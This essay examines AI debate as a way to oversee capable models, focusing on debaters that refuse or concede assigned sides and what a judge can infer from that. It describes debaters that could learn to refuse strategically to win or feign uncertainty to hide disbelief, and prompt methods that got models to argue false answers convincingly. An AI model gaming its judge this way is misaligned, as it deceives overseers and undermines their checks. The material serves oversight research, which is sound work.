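# When an AI debater may refuse to argue its side: what the refusal reveals and how it can be exploited

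## How AI debate works and why debaters are told which side to take

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check them. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, usually weaker or less informed than the models, picks one. Suppose a researcher sets up a debate about United States policy towards supersonic aviation in the 1970s. One model has to argue that the policy restricted a market that already existed. The other has to argue that supersonic aircraft never existed, so the policy amounted to exploratory research. The second model replies that this is false and refuses to argue for it.

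A debater's refusal to argue its assigned side may give the judge the right answer before anyone has made an argument, though the debate was meant to let the judge find that answer by weighing arguments. A model rewarded for winning could also learn to refuse whenever it expects to lose, regardless of which side is right.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 debate questions of this kind. The refusal is hypothetical. A debater's assigned side is the answer it is told to defend, chosen by an experimenter or a coin toss. A debater refuses when it openly declines to defend that answer. If it begins to argue and then admits that its opponent is right, it has conceded rather than refused, even if the judge draws the same conclusion.

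### The game and its single-speaker rival

Three researchers at OpenAI proposed the method. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the simplest version in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater won.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, so that one side's gain is the other's loss.

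Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge only has to settle the point at which the argument stopped, not compare everything about Alaska with everything about Bali. Resigning was therefore part of the game from the start, as a way for a debater to concede after running out of arguments.

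Later experiments kept the outline but varied the timing. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), both debaters wrote at the same time in each of three rounds and saw only what the other had written in earlier rounds. The debaters could read a short story, while the judge could see only the passages they quoted, which simulated the knowledge gap between a strong AI system and its supervisor. The alternative is to let the second speaker read the first speaker's argument before answering. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two formats and found no significant difference in how often the judge was right. On moral and other subjective questions, though, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that taking turns favoured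 whoever spoke second. Timing also matters when a debater refuses. If the debaters take turns, the second speaker can build its opening on the first speaker's refusal, but if they write at the same time, the opponent has already written a full opening before it sees the refusal.

Researchers test whether a second debater helps the judge by comparing debate with consultancy. In consultancy, a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge accepts or rejects it, often after questioning the consultant. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* and assigned the consultant the wrong answer to defend half the time. They meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to produce outputs people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the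 model learns to sound right. Assigning the consultant a false answer shows how badly such raters can be misled when no second debater objects.

### What the reward is and what training on it does

In the most recent large training experiment, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one player, Alice, solved a mathematics problem and a second, Bob, criticised the solution. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. Leaving aside penalties for format and length, Alice's reward, r, was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was 1 − r, so six votes out of eight gave her 0.75 and him 0.25.

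The two rewards always add up to 1, which makes the game constant-sum. Subtracting one half from each reward makes them add up to zero, as in the 2018 proposal, without changing either player's best move. The total is fixed because both players are usually copies of the same model, and if both could score well at once, they might do so by not pointing out each other's mistakes. With a fixed total, a debater can raise its own reward only by lowering its opponent's, and exposing a mistake is an obvious way to do that.

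Michael and colleagues used a different scale for their human debaters. They scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. An undecided judge gives both debaters a score of −1, while a judge who is 90% sure gives them about −0.15 and −3.3, so the sum of the scores varies even though the debaters still want opposite outcomes. They penalized the judge, but not the debaters, for each extra round, because penalizing debaters would have given one who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly.

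In most debate experiments, researchers don't train the models. They instruct existing models to debate and measure how often the judge is right. To train a debater, researchers run many debates and adjust the model after each verdict so that the arguments that earned more reward become more likely. In self-play, the same model argues both sides. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, this way. They assigned each debater a side and set its reward to the judge's expected confidence in that side. After training, the judge was right 4 percentage points more often. The same kind of training in consultancy, where the model has no opponent, showed no such trend.

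In both projects, the reward depended on convincing the judge, not on which answer was correct, so truth mattered only to the extent that true answers are easier to defend. This limitation showed when Kenton and colleagues left the length of Bob's critiques unrestricted. The critiques grew much longer and Bob won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long texts. A word limit balanced the game. Debate then reached a peak accuracy of 74.7% on unseen problems, against 72.6% for the same model trained without a critic, and stayed accurate for longer while the other model learned to fool the judge.

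### Why a lie should lose

The case for debate rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Their example is a photograph that two debaters can see but the judge cannot. Alice says, truthfully, that it shows a cat, and points to a small rectangle whose centre is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has claimed it shows a dog, cannot admit to an eye there, so he says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie needs another to support it and has to fit more of the picture, until the dispute narrows to a single pixel, which Alice is allowed to show the judge.

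They hoped that, if the claim holds, both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could in every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only its own. They supported this with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge limited to quick computations (polynomial time) can settle the class of problems called NP by checking one party's evidence. The same judge, watching two perfect debaters, can settle the class PSPACE, which contains NP and is believed to be much larger. The analogy assumes flawless play and a judge who follows an exact procedure, and they made clear that experiments would have to test whether the claim is true of real judges and real models.

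"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment in which an image classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9% if the liar had to name a digit in advance and stick to it. Without that commitment, accuracy rose to 74.4%, about half the gain.

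Evidence from language models is favourable but uneven. Khan and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and that this advantage grew as the models became more persuasive overall. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found the same advantage in every debater they tested, but no clear sign that it grew.

Both studies counted a debater as dishonest if its answer was wrong according to an answer key. Carro and colleagues objected in 2025 that a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it to be false, and that a debater sincerely convinced of a wrong answer may argue for it as well as anyone. They therefore measured belief first, by putting 300 questions to four models five times each. They then reworded the questions and discarded every one on which any model changed its position, which left 145. The models were more persuasive when defending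 positions they already held, but when another model compared arguments in pairs, it rated those written against the debater's belief as better. The distinction between false and believed false is essential to understanding refusal, because a model can only decline to argue for what it believes to be false, and it may be mistaken.

### From chosen sides to assigned ones

In the original debate game, the debaters chose their own answers, which "may be the same", so neither had to lie. According to Irving and colleagues, this spares designers from having to work out in advance what would fool a human, and from explicitly training a model to deceive. Refusing to argue a side becomes a problem only when someone else assigns it, because a debater that chooses its own answer can reject one and give another.

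The same three researchers did assign sides in their experiments. In the digit experiment, they decided in advance which player would be honest and which would lie, reasoning that a well-trained debater would choose honesty if honesty beats every liar. For a version of the photograph game played by people, they recommended assigning sides at random, since both players might otherwise prefer to tell the truth, leaving nothing to test.

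Michael and colleagues made this device the standard design. They recruited people, mostly from New York University's debate team, to argue about short stories that the judge had not read, and they assigned the answers so that one debater always defended the correct answer and the other an incorrect one. They wanted to know whether a judge could tell the two apart. If both debaters had chosen the right answer, the judge would have succeeded by agreeing with them, and the experiment would have measured how much the debaters knew. With assigned sides, a judge who learned nothing would be right half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time in debate and 74% in consultancy.

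One of the experimenters gave a further reason for assigning sides in a discussion beneath Roger's (2024) essay *Open consultancy*, which argued for letting the model choose. If a model is already right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, without supervising anything. Assigning the model right and wrong answers equally often removes that advantage and makes the accuracies of different methods comparable. In the same reply, the experimenter said that training for actual use should work differently, with the model picking the answer it expects to be most convincing. The 2023 paper likewise recommended that trained debaters generate their own answers.

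Several later designs restore some of the debaters' freedom to choose a side. In the "open debate" of the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, one debater defends the answer that the model gives when asked directly, but the other still has to oppose it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removes the requirement to oppose. In its proposer-critic debate, one model gives and defends an answer, and the critic may agree or disagree with it. Both can win or both can lose, so the game is no longer constant-sum. The 2026 training experiment on mathematics restored free choice only in part. Kenton and colleagues assigned no answers, and one version of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. But Bob's reward was still 1 − r, so truthfully confirming a solution helped to push r towards 1 and his own reward towards 0.

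Free choice does not guarantee sincerity either. In 2025, Carro and colleagues described to models a judge whose views conflicted with the models' own, then let the models pick a side. The models tended to pick the side that matched the judge's views. Roger's argument for free choice works without sincerity, as long as the best case for the true answer is more convincing than the best case for the false one. Under that condition, even a model that would prefer to mislead gets more reward by choosing the true answer. If the false answer has the more convincing case, free choice rewards the model for choosing it instead.

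### Two reasons to permit refusal

Experiments that need one debater on each side still assign sides, but one reason to let a debater decline is practical. Developers train most available models to be honest, and such models sometimes decline or concede when told to defend a falsehood, whether or not the rules allow it. In 2026, Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep its arguments consistent with its side, because models "fine-tuned to be truthful" might otherwise drift towards a shared position. If some debaters will refuse anyway, researchers can at least specify in the protocol what follows from a refusal.

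The second is some researchers' fear that rewarding a model for defending answers it believes false will make it more willing to deceive elsewhere. The closest the founding paper comes to this is the remark about not explicitly training for deception, which Irving and colleagues offered as a reason for their design, not as a finding. It is also disputable whether arguing an assigned side is deception when the judge knows the sides are assigned. Some developers' rules treat persuasive writing on request as compatible with honesty.

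Michael and colleagues, by contrast, warned against weakening the dishonest debater artificially, for instance by training only models already made helpful and honest. Honest debaters would then never practise against the strongest lies, and the first lies to succeed might come from far more capable systems. A debater allowed to decline every false answer is weakened in this way.

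## What models do when told to defend an answer they reject

A debater told to defend a false answer has options besides obeying and refusing. In an invented example, two debaters argue about whether 91 is prime, meaning it has no divisors except 1 and itself. It isn't, since 7 × 13 = 91, but the judge is bad at arithmetic. A coin toss assigns the claim that 91 is prime to a debater who knows the factors.

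### Four responses to a false answer

The debater may refuse openly, before making any argument: "I won't argue that 91 is prime, because it isn't."

The model may start to argue and then concede: "No number from 2 to 6 divides 91, which suggests that it is prime. But 7 does, so my opponent is right." Khan and colleagues use "self-defeating behaviour" to describe both of these responses, as well as hints that stop short of an admission.

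The model may defend its assigned answer with a poor argument, without admitting that the answer is wrong. For example, a model told to argue that 91 is prime might write, "91 is odd, and many odd numbers are prime."

If the rules let a debater choose its side, it can argue that 91 is not prime without refusing anything, because nobody assigned it the other answer.

The judge can see a refusal or a concession only if it appears in the text the experimenters pass on. Khan and colleagues gave their debaters a space for private notes, which the judge never saw. If a debater writes in its notes that 91 isn't prime and then argues that it is, the judge sees no concession. For some debaters, they also generated up to 32 drafts of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. A draft containing a concession would presumably have scored badly, so the judge may have seen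 fewer concessions than the debaters wrote.

A judge can see that an argument is weak but not why. The debater may lack skill, it may be holding back, or there may be no good case for the false answer. Debate relies on the last of these. Disbelief also doesn't reliably make a model write carelessly. In their 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues found that models cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more when they argued against their own views. A judge who took half-hearted writing as a sign of disbelief might have suspected the wrong debater.

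A chosen side looks the same as an assigned one in the transcript, so the judge can learn from the choice only if they know the debater had one. They can then learn a lot. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues let consultants argue for whichever side they preferred on disputed claims about climate change, and the preferred side was correct 92.5% of the time.

In the proposer-critic debate of Elasky and colleagues, the critic reasons about which stance to take before it argues, and both debaters can read that reasoning for the rest of the debate. A commenter on their essay *When does debate help a weak judge* objected that this sounded more like a grader with some added structure than an adversarial debate. The reply was that the design was indeed not adversarial. A critic that is free to agree is under no pressure to defend a falsehood, but the experiment then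 can't show how well a judge copes with a debater that defends one.

### Refusing because of the topic

A model may also refuse for reasons unrelated to truth. *InspireDebate* (2025) reports that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, when asked to argue for abandoning marriage, replied that it couldn't provide an argument for that position. The question has no factual answer, so the model can't have been declining to state a falsehood.

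*InspireDebate* attributes such refusals to safety training, which teaches models to avoid controversial content. It reports that a small Qwen model often declined sensitive topics too. Versions of the two models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, seemed to refuse only rarely. They were the same size as the models that refused, so the difference probably came from training.

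A debater may also refuse to argue its side of a factual question. Suppose the question is which of two cleaning products gives off a poisonous gas when mixed with bleach. The debater assigned the correct product may decline because it treats the subject as dangerous. A judge who took every refusal as an admission that the assigned answer is wrong would then pick the wrong product.

Experimenters could check for this by assigning the same model the opposite side. If it refuses both sides, the topic is probably the reason. If it refuses only one, the reason is still unclear, because a model might refuse to argue for abandoning marriage but readily argue against abandoning it, without treating either position as false. The wording of the refusal may help identify the reason, but the Llama model gave none.

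### Why concessions were rare on stories and common on exam questions

Khan and colleagues give the most detailed account of concessions. They ran their main experiments between late 2023 and January 2024, using debaters that newer models have since surpassed, including GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1. Debaters and consultants assigned the wrong answer often conceded, even when explicitly instructed not to. Khan and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which encourages honesty.

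Debaters rarely conceded in the debates about short stories. The stories had a median length of about 7,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Each debate was between the correct answer and the "best distractor", the wrong option that human readers had rated most plausible. A long story contains many passages that can seem to support either answer, so a debater could make a case for the wrong one by quoting selectively.

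Concessions were common on two other datasets, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and AQuA (algebra problems). A debater assigned a wrong answer on these questions might need something close to a proof of a false result, and it often conceded when it couldn't make one convincing. Sometimes it put a subtle error into its working to reach the assigned answer and then pointed out the error itself.

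Honesty training alone can't explain this difference, because models with the same kind of training argued for wrong answers about stories without conceding. The difficulty of making a plausible case seems to matter a great deal. A debater that concedes on an algebra problem may have run out of plausible things to write, like the debater in the original game who resigns. But the models' beliefs may also have differed, since a model that can check a calculation is probably more certain that an answer is false than one that has to infer a character's motives from a story. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

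Debaters conceded more often when Khan and colleagues added a step called critique-and-refinement. A critic model that had read the story wrote several criticisms of the debater's draft, another model picked the most helpful one, and the debater revised its draft in response. A debater on the wrong side might be unable to satisfy the criticism. For example, if the criticism called for a quotation that proved the debater's point and the story contained none, the debater might give up the point.

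Debaters on the wrong side were more likely to mention in their arguments that they had received a critique, so Khan and colleagues discarded any revision that contained the word "critique". Claude 2.1 occasionally refused to revise an argument on ethical grounds. When it did, the researchers used the argument it had written before the critique, so the judge never saw the refusal.

Rewording a short part of the consultant's instructions caused concessions on an extra 3% of all questions, and minor edits during critique-and-refinement sometimes added 2 to 3%. These figures are increases in the concession rate, and they come from prompts that Khan and colleagues were already trying to improve.

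They found that several changes reduced concessions:

- They repeated the assigned answer in the message that asked for a revision.
- They told the debater explicitly not to concede.
- They let the debater ignore any criticism that would damage its case.
- They told the critic to help the debater keep arguing for its side, without quotations if the story offered none.
- They had consultants restate their side in their private notes, along with the importance of not conceding.
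- They inserted a message, written as if by the debater, confirming which answer it had to defend. This noticeably helped Claude 2.1.

Changing the prompts didn't solve the refusal problem on MMLU and AQuA. Improvements that worked for Claude models sometimes failed on GPT models, so Khan and colleagues tested each change on both. They also trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on transcripts of human debates, but it couldn't produce compelling debates or follow complicated instructions. They suggested that "helpful-only" models, which are trained to follow instructions but not to refuse them, would do better on these datasets.

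When the debater on the wrong side was given its own instructions, with advice on how to deceive, judges became more accurate, usually because the debater admitted that it was defending the incorrect answer. This gain is useless when nobody knows which side is wrong. Khan and colleagues therefore recommended giving both debaters identical instructions, apart from the assigned answer, and choosing prompts by how often debaters won across both sides. A prompt that causes concessions can raise the judge's accuracy, but it lowers the debater's win rate.

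### Getting GPT-4 to write a wrong proof

In spring 2024, participants in an AI safety course tried running these debates on the abstract algebra questions in MMLU. They wanted to know whether true answers would still be easier to defend if the debaters were actively deceptive. Using slightly modified versions of Khan and colleagues' prompts, they immediately found that GPT-4's default behaviour was self-defeating, even when they told it not to depart from its assigned answer.

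The judge caused trouble as well. GPT-3.5 was right in seven cases out of eight when its instructions told it to "think about" the arguments, and in two out of eight when they told it to "think thoroughly through" them. The participants set full debates aside and looked for a way to get one convincing argument for a wrong answer. They arrived at a sequence of four prompts:

1. Answer the question as well as possible.
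2. Given this incorrect answer, list the mistakes that could have led to it.
3. Choose one mistake and describe in detail how it leads to the answer.
4. Write out the complete incorrect solution as a confident student would.

This almost eliminated self-defeating answers on the algebra questions, even though the prompts openly called the answer incorrect. Khan and colleagues had found that such wording made a debater more likely to concede. The results may differ because their debaters had to persuade a judge that a false answer was true, while the four prompts asked for a sample of a student's mistake, which a model can write without itself claiming anything false.

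The method is limited because someone has to know which answer is wrong before using the second prompt, and nobody knows this in the cases where AI debate is meant to help. The prompts also produce only one solution, whereas a debater has to defend its solution over several rounds against an opponent who may find the mistake. The participants described the prompts as suitable for many subjects, but the evidence they reported came from abstract algebra. They did not answer their original question of whether true answers keep their advantage against deceptive debaters.

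### Instructions and question design since 2024

Later experimenters have mostly tried to prevent concessions through their instructions or their choice of questions. In their 2026 experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, Carro and colleagues told each debater in the rules, "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement", and repeated the ban in the instructions for the opening round. They gave consultants the same order.

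Their requirement that debaters argue consistently addressed a less obvious way of giving up a side. A debater can use ambiguous language to keep its assigned wording while agreeing with its opponent in substance. In the debate about supersonic aviation, the debater assigned the false statement could say that American policy in the 1970s involved exploratory research, and then describe research done while supersonic airliners were already flying. Without admitting anything, it would have stopped disagreeing with its opponent about whether supersonic aircraft existed.

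To prevent this, Carro and colleagues gave each debater a general claim to build on as well as a specific statement to defend. The debater on the false side had to reason from the claim that supersonic aircraft had never existed, "even if it conflicts with your prior knowledge", and could never assume the opposite. The experiments varied the judges, their prior beliefs and how they reached a decision, but not these instructions, so the results don't show how often Claude Opus 4.5 would have conceded without them.

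Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, instead removed the wrong options from multiple-choice questions. They argued that keeping those options would have forced models to defend obviously incorrect answers. One debater defended the official answer, and removing the options left the other free to propose an alternative. Eleven models debated 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Cao and Zhao used the debates to measure how well models reason, not to supervise them.

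Suppose a question asks for the smallest prime factor of 91, and the wrong options include 2. If the options are removed, the second debater can propose 13, which is at least a factor. But 13 is still wrong, so the model still has to defend a false answer, though a less absurd one. Cao and Zhao also told the second debater that the official answer was incorrect. If the model believed this, it had less reason to refuse. However, this requires knowing the official answer, and it gives the two debaters different instructions, which Khan and colleagues had advised against.

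At least one recent design allows concession. A prompt in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) assigns each debater an answer to defend, but also tells it to point out errors on either side, "adopt valid points, and converge to the best-supported conclusion". A debater that follows this prompt should concede when its opponent is clearly right. Concession rates are therefore hard to compare between experiments, because a debater that concedes may be following its instructions or breaking them, depending on the prompt.

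Nobody appears to have published how often models released in 2025 or 2026 refuse or concede in debate, but research on persuasion offers some related evidence. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had language models discuss questions of science, logic and probability with people in text conversations of up to five minutes. Each question had two possible answers, and the model argued for the one it was assigned. Some of the false answers proved hard to defend coherently.

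The instructions in the first experiment may have discouraged refusals and concessions. They permitted false statements and explained that the participants had agreed to temporary deception and would learn the truth afterwards. The questions also allowed plausible wrong answers, since people in a preliminary survey got only 47% right on average. In the experiment, GPT-4.5 was evidently able to argue persuasively for false answers, winning people over in 82% of the final conversations when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

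These models were trying to persuade people who often didn't know the answer, whereas a debater faces a better-informed opponent. Once the opponent has written that 7 × 13 = 91, a debater that still has to call 91 prime has few arguments left, so concessions could be more common in debate than in these conversations.

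## How a refusal gives the answer away

If a debater refuses to argue that 91 is prime, a judge who can't factor the number can still guess that it isn't. How reliable the guess is depends on how often the debater's beliefs are right and how closely its refusals follow those beliefs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines the two.

### What one refusal is worth

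The simplest case is consultancy on a question with two possible answers. A coin toss decides which answer the model must defend, so its side is as likely to be false as true. Khan and colleagues produced the same even odds by running consultancy twice on each question, once for the correct answer and once for the incorrect one. Three numbers describe the model:

- q is the chance that its belief about the question is right.
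- f is the chance that it refuses when it thinks its side is false.
- t is the chance that it refuses when it thinks its side is true, for instance because the topic seems dangerous.

The calculation assumes that the model is equally reliable whichever answer is correct, and that its refusals depend only on its belief, so it doesn't cover models that refuse in order to win or mislead.

Suppose the side is false. The model recognises this with probability q and then refuses with probability f. Otherwise it mistakes the side for true, with probability 1 − q, and refuses with probability t. The total chance of a refusal is qf + (1 − q)t. If the side is true, the same reasoning gives qt + (1 − q)f. Because the starting odds are even, the probability that a refused side is false is the first total divided by the sum of the two, and that sum simplifies to f + t:

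P(side false | refusal) = (qf + (1 − q)t) / (f + t)

Take a model with q = 0.9, f = 0.8 and t = 0.02. These values are invented, but they describe a fairly knowledgeable model that usually declines to defend what it disbelieves. Over 1,000 consultancies, the expected results are:

| | Model refuses | Model argues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side is false | 361 | 139 | 500 |
| Side is true | 49 | 451 | 500 |
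| Total | 410 | 590 | 1,000 |

Of the 410 sides the model refuses to argue, 361 (88%) are false. Of the 590 it agrees to argue, 451 (76%) are true. A judge who rejects every refused side and accepts every other side, without reading the arguments, is therefore right 812 times out of 1,000, or 81% of the time. If the model never refused, the same judge would be right half the time.

The judge's accuracy under this rule has a simple general form:

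Accuracy = ½ + (q − ½)(f − t)

The first bracket measures how much better than chance the model's beliefs are, and the second measures how well its refusals separate the sides it disbelieves from those it believes. When f = 1 and t = 0, the model refuses exactly the sides it thinks false, and the judge is right with probability q. If f and t are equal, as they would be for a model that refuses purely because of the topic, the judge learns nothing from the refusals and is right half the time.

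Rare refusals can be strong evidence but help the judge very little overall. If the model refuses only a tenth of the sides it disbelieves and none of the others, a side it refuses is 90% likely to be false. But the model refuses in only 5% of consultancies, so the judge's accuracy rises to 54%.

### The judge learns a belief, with its mistakes

In the example, a refusal leaves the judge 98% sure that the model thinks its side is false (0.8 divided by 0.82), but only 88% sure that the side is false, because the model is wrong one time in ten. Even perfectly consistent refusals couldn't raise the second figure above 90%. A bare refusal contains no reasons, so the judge can't separate the model's correct beliefs from its mistaken ones. If the model had written that 7 × 13 = 91, the judge could have checked this with a calculator, however unreliable the model was.

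Adding a second debater doesn't raise the limit if it is a copy of the first, because both hold the same belief. Suppose the two copies decide independently whether to refuse, and one refuses while the other agrees to argue. The judge is now almost certain what the model believes, but the probability that the refused side is false rises only from 88% to just under 90%.

The limit matters most where the model is usually wrong. Suppose that, on some set of questions, most of the model's training texts repeat the same mistake, so that q is only 0.3. With f and t as before, a refused side is only 31% likely to be false, so the refusal is evidence in the side's favour. A judge who doesn't know this and keeps rejecting refused sides is right 34% of the time, well below chance. More consistent refusals would lower the judge's accuracy further, to 30% with f = 1 and t = 0.

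A judge who knew that q was 0.3 could choose the opposite of what the refusals suggested and be right 66% of the time. But people often learn from the same kinds of text as models do, and a judge who shared the model's misconception would see the refusal as confirming what they already thought.

An average value of q can hide such questions. If q is 0.3 on a tenth of the questions and about 0.97 on the rest, it still averages 0.9, and the judge scores 81% overall. The judge can't tell from a refusal which kind of question it is facing.

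Researchers can estimate q by testing a model on questions with known answers. Rahman and colleagues found a figure of 92.5% for consultants choosing their own side, which is a reasonable estimate of q for similar models and similar claims about climate change. But debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, and q may be much lower on those.

### Why buyers treat silence as bad news

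Economists have studied a similar inference in markets where a seller knows more than the buyers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with closed boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller can label the box for free. Buyers can count the apples after the sale, so they would discover a false label, and Grossman assumes that sellers don't lie. Sellers can still write something vague, such as "at least three apples", or nothing at all.

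Suppose that every number of apples is equally likely and that buyers start by drawing no conclusion from a missing label. They pay for 50 apples, the average. This can't last:

1. Sellers with more than 50 apples label their boxes, because the true number earns them more.
2. The boxes without labels now hold between 0 and 50 apples. Buyers realise this and pay for only 25.
3. Sellers with 26 to 50 apples now gain by labelling their boxes too.
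4. The average in the remaining boxes falls again, more sellers label theirs, and the process continues until only the empty boxes have no label.

Economists call this unravelling. Grossman derived its end result more directly. If an unlabelled box held, say, three apples, the seller could have written "at least three" and charged more, so buyers conclude that it holds none. By the same reasoning, they take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven".

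Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. In equilibrium, provided the buyer takes every report into account, the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the purchase. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is as unfavourable as it could be, an attitude Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best strategy is full disclosure.

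A debater that believes its side has a case to make and no reason to keep quiet, like Grossman's seller with a full box. Refusals therefore come mostly from debaters that disbelieve their side, and a judge who knows this treats a refusal as evidence against that side. Grossman's sellers stay silent to protect their price, whereas the debater may only be declining to state a falsehood. The judge can still draw the same inference, because it depends on which debaters refuse and not on why they do.

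The comparison doesn't hold when the debater agrees to argue. Grossman's seller can't label an empty box as full, but a consultant can argue for a false side, and the model in the example defends a fifth of the sides it believes are false. This is one reason why a side it agrees to argue is only 76% likely to be true, while a label in Grossman's market is certain to be accurate. Training a model to be honest helps prevent false claims, as laws against fraud do in the market, but less reliably.

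### When the silent party may not know

Unravelling requires buyers to know that the seller is informed. Milgrom pointed out that this is a strong assumption, because it means the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested dropping the assumption by letting the number of facts the seller holds vary in a way the buyer can't check, but didn't pursue the idea.

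Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why many company managers withhold forecasts that would move the share price if released, without changing what the company will earn, even though unravelling implies that they should release them. One of his two explanations is that investors can't be sure a manager has a forecast. As *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) summarises the result, those with bad evidence can stay silent and be mistaken for better types who have none.

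Suppose one seller in five in the apple market has never counted the apples, and buyers can't tell which. Among 1,000 sellers, 200 leave their boxes unlabelled because they don't know the number, and their boxes hold 50 apples on average. About 246 others leave off the label because they have counted 30 apples or fewer, and their boxes hold 15 on average. An unlabelled box is therefore worth about 31 apples to a buyer. A seller who has counted 31 or more gains from a label, but one with 10 apples does much better without one, so the unravelling stops there.

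*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) distinguishes Dye's obstacle from another, the cost of disclosure. If labels are expensive, a seller with only a few apples may leave the label off even though every buyer knows that the seller has counted them. Buyers can then conclude that the label wasn't worth its price to the seller.

Dye's condition applies to a debater that refuses because it is unsure. Told to argue that a character in a story was lying, it might reply that the text doesn't settle the matter and decline to take a side. Suppose the model in the earlier example has no view on 30% of questions and refuses 80% of the time on those. On the other questions, q, f and t are unchanged. A side the model refuses to argue is now 71% likely to be false, down from 88%, because nearly half of the refusals occur when the model has no belief to reveal.

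Refusals can lose value in this way even when nobody is hiding anything. In Dye's theory, managers with bad news deliberately pass as uninformed, but an honest debater's refusals lose much of their value simply because the judge may not be able to tell doubt from disbelief. If the debater says which it is and the judge can trust it, the judge can ignore the refusals that come from doubt and treat the others as before. A debater that wanted to conceal its disbelief could exploit that trust by claiming to be unsure.

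Later events sometimes expose a false claim of ignorance. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) considered what happens when investors learn bad news from another source. If managers who had been silent then release information showing that the news isn't as bad as investors feared, they reveal that they had been withholding it. A debater could give itself away in the same way. If it claimed not to know whether the character lied, then quoted the decisive passage to correct its opponent's exaggeration, the judge could infer that it had known more than it admitted.

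### Do people draw the conclusion?

These calculations describe what an ideal judge should conclude. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested what people actually conclude. In a simple laboratory game, a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. The researchers also asked participants about their beliefs, to compare them with their actions.

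Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about information they hadn't been shown, unless they received repeated feedback. The receivers' stated beliefs suggested the same mistake as their actions, so they weren't failing to act on a correct suspicion.

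Such leniency keeps information hidden. Suppose a sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and earns more the higher the receiver guesses. If senders reveal 3, 4 and 5 but hide 1 and 2, a hidden number averages 1.5. If receivers guess 2.5 instead, a sender with a 2 earns more by hiding it. The unravelling argument fails here because it assumes that receivers would lower their guess until every sender with a number above 1 would gain by revealing it.

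Human judges may likewise treat a refusal as weaker evidence than it is. This wouldn't change the verdict of a judge who starts at even odds and has no other evidence. The refusal in the example should raise that judge's confidence that the side is false from 50% to 88%, but if it rises to only 60%, the judge still rejects the side. The mistake can change the verdict if the judge starts with an opinion. If the judge first thinks the assigned side is 70% likely to be true, the refusal should lower this to 24%. A judge who gives the refusal the same reduced weight as before lowers the probability only to 61% and accepts the side.

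Feedback might correct this in research, where the experimenters know the answers and can tell the judge whether each verdict was right. In actual use nobody knows the answers, so a judge would have to practise on easier questions. A judge trained to trust refusals on questions where q is 0.9 would be badly prepared for questions where q is 0.3.

The problem may also be smaller for open refusals than the experiment suggests. Its receivers had to be suspicious of missing information, whereas a debater that writes "I won't argue that 91 is prime, because it isn't" shows even a trusting judge what it thinks. The result applies more closely to a debater that argues its side but leaves out the passage that would refute it.

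### What is known about model judges

Jin and colleagues studied people, but many debate experiments use language models as judges. A model could fail at an earlier step by not noticing that anything is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models could identify what had been removed from a document. The models did poorly, but they improved substantially when a placeholder marked each gap.

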